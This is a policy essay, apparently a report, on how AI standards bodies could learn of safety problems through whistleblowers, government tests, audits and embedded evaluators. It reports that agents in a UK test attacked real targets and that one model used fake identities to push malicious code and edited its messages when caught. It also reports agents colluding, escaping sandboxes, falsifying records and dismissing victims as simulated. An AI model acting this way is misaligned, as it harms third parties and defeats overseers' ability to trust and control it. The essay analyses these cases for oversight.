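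SB 53 does not include private standards committees among the recipients of protected disclosures. NIST might count as a federal authority, but an employee who wrote to an ISO working group, some of whose members may work for rival developers, would be taking a serious risk. In practice, the employee has to report the issue to a regulator, which then has to decide to pass it on to the standards body, as with the incident reports California receives.

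A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees might hesitate even to talk to safety researchers. In October 2026 the company fired three employees who, a spokesperson said, had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and it is unclear who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that somebody would search their personal phones. SB 53 would probably not have protected messages to outside evaluators anyway, because it does not list evaluators as recipients.

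### Flaw reports from outside researchers

A researcher who finds a security flaw in ordinary software usually tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem and then publishes. This works less well for AI. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on other companies' models, so a report to one developer can leave the others exposed. The research itself may also break the company's terms of use, since testing whether a model would help someone carry out a poisoning involves asking it for that help.

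Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted "safe harbors", which would protect good-faith safety research from legal action if the researchers follow established practice. These protections would probably help independent academics most, because they have no contract with the developer and no legal department of their own.

A researcher who has signed no agreement with an AI developer can send a finding to a standards committee immediately. Researchers who accepted special access or a reward may have agreed to wait for the company's consent before sharing what they find. In either case, a single finding shows that a weakness exists but not how often it causes trouble.

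### Government testing in the United States

The US government's testing centre, now called CAISI, has the most direct route from testing to standards because it is part of NIST. A tester who finds the same weakness at three developers works for the same agency as the people who write the guidance.

OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both the American centre and its British counterpart, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In 2025 the American testers found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them. That was useful to OpenAI and its customers, but a standards committee would have wanted to know whether other companies' agents had the same flaws. Whether it could find out depends on what those companies let the centre test and what the centre shares, and by November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research.

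### What the UK institute found in July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the government's science department, has shown that a government can produce evidence itself. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity test 122 times on seven frontier models, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. Each agent had to solve a challenge on a practice network, such as finding protected data. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could fetch their own tools, as a real attacker would. It also switched off the classifiers to measure the models' raw abilities.

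In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and edited its earlier messages when somebody publicly called out the activity. A human reviewer rejected the code.

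Agents also helped each other. One posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and left behind login details that agents in later runs found and used. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. They contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

This was an embarrassing failure of containment by an organisation that tests dangerous models. But AISI published an incident report and a technical report, and the published figures include the number of runs as well as the number of failures. Failures occurred in 10 of 122 runs, a rate of about 8%, whereas the totals that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating do not give a rate. The 8% figure applies only to this set-up, with the internet on and the classifiers off. Mythos 5's 17 actions, against two for the other model, do not by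 themselves show that it is the worse model, because that depends on how many runs each model had and how many of the actions came from the same run.

AISI then investigated why this had happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original test as a simulation and ran the model in it. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

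The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that it is in a simulation. A committee could turn this into a testing requirement with very little rewriting. Without such a requirement, a developer could dismiss a failed test by arguing that the model knew it was being tested. AISI (2026) also concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

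Tests on this scale often miss rare problems. If a model misbehaves in one run in 100, the chance of seeing it at least once in 122 runs is 1 − 0.99¹²², or about 71%. If it misbehaves in one run in 1,000, the chance falls to about 11%. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing billions of runs, and no government tester has nearly that many.

### How the UK lost early access and got it back

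AISI depends on developers to let it test models before their release, and developers can withhold this access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access first, although similar American organisations had it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access to the model.

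On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. ITPro, citing a Politico report, writes that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". The developers may have been willing to cooperate, but a standards body that relied on AISI's results could still have lost them because of the White House's request.

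The US dropped the request in October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which cites the Telegraph. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that AISI would be able to test the latest models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

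The interruption lasted only a few weeks, and AISI had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. It also kept the July results. But during those weeks, a standard requiring developers to pass a government test before each release would have been unworkable in Britain.

### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

Unlike a test of a model, an audit can also examine the company. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the institute AVERI in January 2026 to promote such audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing*, AVERI's founding proposal, proposes that independent experts with secure access to non-public information check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

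The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harms such as addiction to AI. They would include models that never leave the company. The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence a reader can place in the result:

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
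- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted. The methods and organisations needed for this do not exist yet.
- At AAL-4, which is not feasible yet either, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

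The information auditors may need includes the model's internals, the training process, the company's use of computing power, its governance records and staff interviews. They would need more of this information for a wider audit or a higher level of assurance.

An AAL-1 auditor who tested the finished model would probably never have heard of the alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed on 27 June. An AAL-2 auditor could plausibly have read the alert log and asked the staff on call why they let the test continue. But OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own records, so an auditor might need methods available only at the two highest levels to be sure that nobody had tampered with the log.

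Audits should also find issues that no standard mentions yet, which an ordinary compliance check would miss. The proposal allows for this by letting auditors choose their own metrics and widen the scope when they find something that warrants it. It also treats an audit as out of date once its main assumptions no longer hold, so a new release or a serious incident would lead to another review.

The proposal has more than 40 authors, and not all of them endorse every claim. Several work for organisations that assess AI developers or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they could gain from a rule requiring audits. This doesn't discredit the proposal, but it raises the question of who will check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and an oversight body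 like the one that inspects American accounting firms. They also want alternatives to the usual arrangement of companies paying their own auditors.

A standards committee would normally see only a summary of an audit report. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, while everyone else would get a shortened or redacted version. A committee might learn from a summary that a company's monitoring was weak, but not how it failed. It could then identify the issue but would struggle to write a requirement to address it.

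### Audits required by law

Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. A legal duty removes a major weakness of voluntary audits, that the companies with the most to hide can decline them. A developer could still look for a lenient auditor, and an auditor might still be lenient to keep the developer as a client. Standards bodies will also have to wait until 2028 for the first results, and what they learn will depend on how much of the results becomes public.

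California's Assembly Bill 1405 provides for a state registry in which AI auditors enrol, and for a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Almost anyone can currently claim to be an AI auditor, so a list of names and complaints would be a start, although enrolment would not prove that an auditor is competent. A standards body could use such a registry to find auditors who have examined several companies and ask them which problems keep coming up, though their contracts might not let them answer.

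In the EU, developers that have signed the Code of Practice must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code does not specify what this means. They found that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. A developer could provide plenty of one of these and little of the others. An evaluator may learn less from three months with a public version of a model than from a week with an unreleased version and the records of its training.

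### What the developers promised in September 2026

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for a long period, with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring them into his company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later.

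Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

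Meanwhile, the evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers. The evaluators asked for broad access, independent control of their findings and protection from retaliation.

### Evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The company is developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*:

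| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | Their findings, without approval but with redactions | Nobody named |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. A standards body can therefore at least see where evidence is missing and whether METR thought Anthropic had a good reason to withhold it.

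Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Signatories of the open letter had argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Outsiders will find a favourable report from Faculty less convincing than one from METR, even if Faculty's staff do excellent work.

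A METR report published on 5 November gives some idea of what a committee can expect. It came from an earlier agreement, separate from the embedded evaluators. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. This pace would matter to a committee that reviews its standards every five years. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like.

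Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot". He argued that details of what was speeding up its AI development were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable argument for withholding those details, but it would be a bad one for redacting an account of how an agent escaped from a sandbox, since nobody could use that account to train a better model.

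### Evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* goes through the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
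| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

These assessors will see far more than the public does, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. If Apollo finds that training rewarded models for getting around safeguards, or if Transluce finds a blind spot in the alignment tests, a committee could learn of an issue that no incident database would contain.

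Zvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot access OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to some staff, and none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the research team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises come largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

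One of Apollo's terms makes it particularly hard to bring new issues to light. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that staff often ignore an alarm because it goes off too much. If the logs do not show who ignored it and why, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined but cannot publish what the engineer said, so a committee would probably never hear about the alarm.

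Shorter engagements have already produced results that a committee could use. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and in October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times, according to METR's list of publications. Two companies are a small sample, but a standards body might reasonably conclude that developers should regularly have outsiders attack their monitoring.

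### The case for keeping evaluators out

Developers worry that evaluators will leak secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having the company's employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. Either measure would reduce leaks, but an engineer is less likely to admit a mistake in front of a colleague who represents management, and an evaluator who sees only one company cannot tell whether others have the same problem.

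That second drawback is serious for standards bodies, which write rules for the whole industry and, like the FASB, need people who have seen the same question at many companies. At least one AI risk assessment has covered several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The four competitors shared sensitive information with one evaluator, though only for a month-long pilot.

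METR's arrangement at Anthropic restricts who within METR can see the embedded team's work, instead of imposing a ban. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic better than a promise of discretion would, but it also makes it harder for METR to notice when Anthropic and OpenAI have the same problem, unless the embedded team can publish its findings.

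Hackers are a more serious concern than gossip, because an evaluator with access to several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes outside advice on cybersecurity, at least yearly security tests and audits, and automatic escalation of alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. A developer's security team may well be much larger than an evaluator's, so it makes sense to keep the most dangerous material, such as a model's weights, on the developer's computers and let evaluators work there.

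Some technical methods let people test a model without showing each other everything. Secure computation, for example, lets two parties calculate a joint result without revealing their data to each other. MINT Research describes a trial with a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute. In another arrangement, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. These methods suit tests with fixed questions and scores, but they cannot replace interviews on matters such as why somebody ignored an alert.

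Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly, but these summaries may be unreliable. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports. Such errors are hard to catch for readers who are not allowed to see the original.

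Confidentiality terms can also block information that would be safe to share. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. If the contract defines "confidential" broadly, the evaluator might need permission to tell a committee that test environments often contain impossible tasks, even if it named no one. Developers could agree in advance to let evaluators share a short description of any safety problem, without names, code or training methods. An evaluator could then tell NIST or an ISO committee that agents at two companies had escaped through the software that supplied their tools, which would be enough for either body to start asking questions.

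## How AI standards bodies choose what to work on

A standards body does not have to act on a problem it learns about. Someone has to propose work on it, and someone has to approve the proposal. Suppose a university researcher finds that AI agents can leave a test environment through the software that supplies their tools, as OpenAI's agents did in May 2026, and wants every developer to check for this. Her chances of getting the check into a standard depend a good deal on which body she approaches.

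### Votes and offers of help at SC 42

The international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, follows a common rule book, the ISO/IEC Directives, under which individuals cannot propose a standard. A proposal has to come from a national standards body, the committee's secretariat, another ISO or IEC committee, an approved liaison organisation or the management of ISO and IEC. In practice, the researcher would have to convince the experts on her country's AI committee, who would then submit a form with the scope, a justification and at least an outline of the standard.

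Member countries usually have 12 weeks to vote. At least two-thirds of those voting yes or no must be in favour, and in a committee of this size at least five countries must offer experts to do the work. A country that votes no has to explain why, or its vote does not count. Suppose 20 countries vote yes, eight vote no and 12 abstain. The proposal has 71% of the votes that count, but it still fails if only four countries offer an expert.

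The rule about experts stops the committee from starting standards that nobody will write, but it also favours familiar topics such as data quality, in which many countries have specialists. Most engineers who have seen an agent escape work for a few developers, and those developers decide whether to let them join a committee.

### The European Commission's list

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, works mainly from a request that the European Commission made in May 2023. The request listed ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. These match the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An AI agent's escape from a developer's test environment is not clearly covered by any of them.

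Before it sends a request, the Commission has to consult the standards organisations, the groups that represent consumers, workers and small businesses, and a committee of member states. Once the request is sent, CEN and CENELEC have a month to say whether they accept it. The AI Act also allows the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models, so it could request one on containment if its officials thought the problem was serious enough.

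The researcher could write to those officials, go through her national standards body, or ask a consumer group or trade union that takes part in the standards work to raise the issue, but none of them has to reply.

### Comments on NIST's drafts

NIST is easier to reach, because anyone can comment when it publishes a draft or asks for information. It received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations for its main AI guidance, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. But NIST began that project because Congress ordered it to. Congress, the White House and NIST's own leaders largely decide which drafts the public gets to comment on.

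NIST does not have to answer each comment on voluntary guidance. A researcher whose suggestion is not adopted may never learn whether the staff found it wrong, irrelevant or too late, whereas the FASAB would have to tell her how it handled her request. But NIST has technical staff who could try to reproduce the escape, which would be hard for a committee of volunteers.

Since 2025 NIST has also been writing "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with public input and then offers to standards organisations. A zero draft on containment would give SC 42 the outline it asks for, so the researcher would not need to write one herself.

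### The INCITS project on frontier risk

ANSI, which accredits American standards developers, announced the INCITS project on frontier AI in June 2026 without saying who had proposed it. The project covers the whole process of managing risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, was due to moderate a session on the subject at ANSI's July conference, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

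A US researcher would probably go to INCITS first, because its AI committee also prepares the American position in SC 42. Any affected American organisation can join the committee for a fee. ANSI's rules require INCITS to consider written objections to a draft, tell the objector what it decided and why, and allow an appeal. This gives outsiders a stronger right to an answer than they have at SC 42 or NIST, but only once there is a draft.

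ANSI's rules also call for balance among interest groups. Traditionally, no group should hold more than a third of the seats on a body writing a safety standard, or a majority on a body writing any other standard. This limits how many developers can vote, but it doesn't help much if their representatives are the only members who have seen the evidence.

### Reviewing the EU Code of Practice

The independent experts who drafted the Code of Practice took comments from nearly 1,000 participants in 2024 and 2025, and held separate workshops for developers. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office is to encourage updates to the code where appropriate, particularly as new standards appear. The Commission expects a review of it at least every two years.

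The AI Office can get more information than the other bodies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine developers that refuse. A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk in the EU. Our researcher could take her finding to a member of that panel, and passing it on would not require a vote of 40 countries.

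A developer can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but it still has to obey the Act, which lets the Commission demand information from it.

### How the five compare

| | SC 42 | JTC 21 | NIST | INCITS | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May outsiders submit issues? | Only through a national body or liaison organisation | Through a national body, a partner organisation or the Commission | Yes, mainly when NIST asks for comments | Yes, by joining or commenting | When the AI Office consults, or through the scientific panel |
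| Must the body answer? | Members must vote on a formal proposal | CEN and CENELEC must answer the Commission, not the public | No | Yes, if someone objects to a draft in writing | No |
| Does it have its own monitoring staff? | No | No | Yes, including people who test models | No | Yes, at the AI Office |
| May it demand information? | No | No | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| How often does it revise? | Review at least every five years | Review at least every five years | No general cycle; review of the AI risk framework due by 2028 | Review at least every five years | Review at least every two years |
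| Who takes part? | National delegations | European national delegations and partner organisations | NIST staff, with public comments | American members who pay a fee | Independent drafters, with comments from developers and others |

SC 42, JTC 21 and INCITS have nobody whose job is to look for new problems and no right to demand information, so they depend heavily on what their members know and are willing to say. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, sorted 143 members of JTC 21 by employer and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies.

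That figure counts people, but the votes belong to the national bodies. It counts a member who drafts half a standard the same as one who never attends, and a consultant may be working for a hospital or a ministry. Many of the companies do not train frontier models. A committee full of industry people could therefore easily have no member who knows how often agents escape.

### Safety tests that nobody updates

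Standards often rely on tests that other people maintain, and those people may hear even less from industry than a standards committee does. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks in companies or universities, on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a method for scoring a model's answers. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026.

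Interviewees who had created benchmarks often did not know whether anyone used them. One had put his online and presented it at a conference, but said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used." Even those who had tried out or adapted a benchmark with real clients wanted more feedback from the wider industry.

Only one of the five benchmark creators regularly updated his benchmark. He thought a prompt was valid only until he shared it, so he gave each dataset an expected expiry date. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, although they knew the benchmarks could become outdated because harmful content changes and AI developers may train models on published test questions. Updating took too much time and money, or needed new data they could not get. One of the four had planned to improve his benchmark but lost the incentive when he heard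 nothing about who was using it.

The participants who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They used deliberate attacks on the model, user logs and user feedback, and changed their tests as they learned more. Developers' tests therefore improve when something goes wrong, while the benchmarks available to the public may not have changed for years.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and selected. They recruited five people through their contacts and social media, so the study cannot show how common this is. None of the benchmarks dealt with agents escaping from a sandbox, but the incentives they describe could easily apply there too. If a standard required developers to pass a published containment test, a developer would learn something about the test's weaknesses from every escape, but the test's author would learn nothing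 unless the developer got in touch. A model could keep passing the test long after the developer's own staff had stopped taking it seriously.

Li and colleagues suggest that organisations such as NIST could collect feedback on benchmarks and pass it on. They also want rules for when to update or retire a benchmark. NIST already works on the subject, and published a draft on benchmark evaluations of language models in 2026. Benchmarks lack the version numbers and out-of-date warnings that software libraries have, and people keep citing old ones. A standards body could refuse to cite a test unless somebody had agreed to maintain it and developers had agreed to report the failures it missed.

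### Can a slow committee set rules for the frontier?

Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, drew on 50 interviews with experts on AI standards. The interviewees praised international standards organisations for their reputation, procedures and broad membership, but saw problems with participation, with handling questions of values and with keeping up with the technology. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should deal with well-established issues and work with new partner organisations on the newest technical issues.

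This seems a sensible division, although a single problem can involve both old and new issues. An agent that escapes through its tool supply involves an old issue, the security of software suppliers, and a new one, a model that looks for a way out because its task is impossible. Each organisation could assume that the other was dealing with the problem. Somebody would need to receive every issue and decide which organisation should handle it.

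### Demis Hassabis's plan

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a new American standards body on 14 July 2026. The body would resemble FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, with government backing and most of its funding from AI developers. According to TechCentral, independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, which would also include representatives of industry, government and the open-source community.

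The body would learn about problems mainly by testing frontier models, which developers would voluntarily share up to 30 days before release. It would look for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its release in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

At first any developer could refuse, but later it could do so only by staying out of the American market. Hassabis did not explain how the body would get Chinese developers to submit their models, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, objects to the voluntary stage because "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," TechCentral reports.

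Testing before release would also have come too late for some of the 2026 incidents. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype, and the agent in the Medicare case was internal too. A body that first saw a model 30 days before launch would have had no reason to know about either, unless developers had to report what happened during training.

Other problems appear after release. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, researchers at Amazon got around one of its safeguards. The US government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, and Anthropic disabled both models worldwide for two weeks, though it disputed that the flaw was severe. The standards body Hassabis proposed would handle such flaws more calmly, through an agreed process for fixing them, but it would still need outsiders to report them.

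*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, points out that evaluators currently get access when a company chooses, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Elham Tabassi used to be NIST's chief AI adviser, and Vinh Nguyen held a similar post at the National Security Agency. The paper suggests that developers sign multi-year agreements covering both money and access, including access to internal models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one.

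Nguyen and colleagues also propose keeping industry money out of the process that defines what "safe" means and spending it on shared testing equipment instead. This would make it harder for funders to keep an awkward subject off the agenda. However, someone else would have to pay for the work on definitions, and they do not name a source beyond "neutral, non-industry money".

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

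Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have launched their planned Standards Authority, as none of them had announced a launch by early December 2026. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027.

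Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. A draft White House order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

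The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run its own tests. Some members thought the government's testing centre lacked the resources to do the testing, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

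Rules on incident reports could make this body very well informed if it received the reports and studied them for patterns. The published accounts of the plan do not mention a way for outsiders to submit issues or a duty to respond to those who do. The organisers discussed Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as a possible scientific adviser, though they had not yet approached everyone on their list. She would know what evaluators find inside AI companies, but METR's confidentiality agreements would limit what she could tell the authority.

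As the plan stands, any developer could refuse to give the Standards Authority information. Stan notes that the reports do not describe the Authority's enforcement powers. By contrast, federal law requires most brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation, and FINRA can demand a member's records and bar people who refuse. Without a law like that, a developer that disliked a question from the Authority could ignore it or leave.

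Separately, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic told the White House they would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors could find problems that no outside body knows about, but the announced milestones do not require them to report those problems to any such body.

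### A regulator with examiners

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the American advocacy group ARI, would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for AI companies' safety frameworks and raise them in regular cycles. The rules would apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would publish its framework.

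The regulator would have several ways to hear about problems:

- government teams would test models, and examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve's bank supervisors would inspect each company's safety practices;
- companies would have to report safety incidents promptly;
- the law would protect whistleblowers who disclosed violations;
- companies would file quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research, and report any major change within four business days.

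Two features are particularly useful for finding new issues. Examiners would have to report any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the standards nor the company's framework covered. They would also judge whether a framework was good enough, not just whether the company followed it, and their findings would inform the next set of standards.

Covered companies could not lawfully refuse to take part. A company could still leave something out of a report, as Cruise did, but ARI proposes penalties for knowingly false statements and protection for companies that correct their own errors in good faith. A company would never face a penalty just for making a truthful disclosure, but it would not have immunity for what the disclosure reveals, so its lawyers might still worry.

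The plan has gaps. It would not cover a developer that spent $90 million on training, however capable its models were. The quarterly reports cover automated research and might not include a near miss in a security test. Above all, Congress would have to pass the plan. California's experts have recommended something similar for the state, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, according to Random Lengths News, but that plan also needs legislation.

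### A board for audit standards

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues proposed relying on auditors instead. They argued that publishing more audit standards could do harm, because companies would face many inconsistent documents that soon went out of date. They wanted a permanent board to write audit methods and update them as the technology changed. Auditors would examine the whole development process, including training, not only the finished model.

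Such a board would presumably learn about new problems from the auditors who used its methods, much as the FASB hears from the large accounting firms. An auditor who had seen agents escape at two developers could ask the board to change the procedure for everyone. The board would not need to know which developers were involved, but it would still depend on what developers let auditors see and pass on.

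### Speed, expertise and self-interest

Developers have a good argument for building a standards body themselves. They employ many of the people who understand frontier models and can pay for the computing power that large tests need. ARI, which wants the government in charge, accepts that the companies have the deepest technical expertise. Nguyen and colleagues think that industry could fund and staff most of what is missing, but that someone else has to bring the parties together.

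A small group of companies can probably write a rule faster than 40 countries can, but speed is a weaker argument for a developer-run standards body than it seems. The European quality management standard took almost three and a half years, while Hassabis wanted his proposed standards body running within six months. Nearly five months after he published the plan, the developers had not announced a chief executive for their version. A small group can also drop a subject more quickly, and outsiders might never know that anyone had raised it.

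Developers would have an obvious reason to drop some subjects. A rule that made them count and publish near misses would cost them money and embarrass them. Requiring every new competitor to pay for a month of testing would cost the incumbents relatively little, and might do real good. But if a body passed many rules of that kind and few that hurt its founders, outsiders would be right to question how it chose its agenda.

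Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect. The plan partly supports his complaint. According to 李, the organisers did not expect to include Meta and many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, but the authority's standards could apply to them later. Those developers might then have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

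Gomez has interests of his own, because Cohere came last when Stelling and colleagues scored developers' safety frameworks, and a demanding standard would probably require more changes there than at Anthropic. But he does not object to common standards as such. Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, whose signatories promise to develop and follow common technical standards, allow some independent testing and give early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

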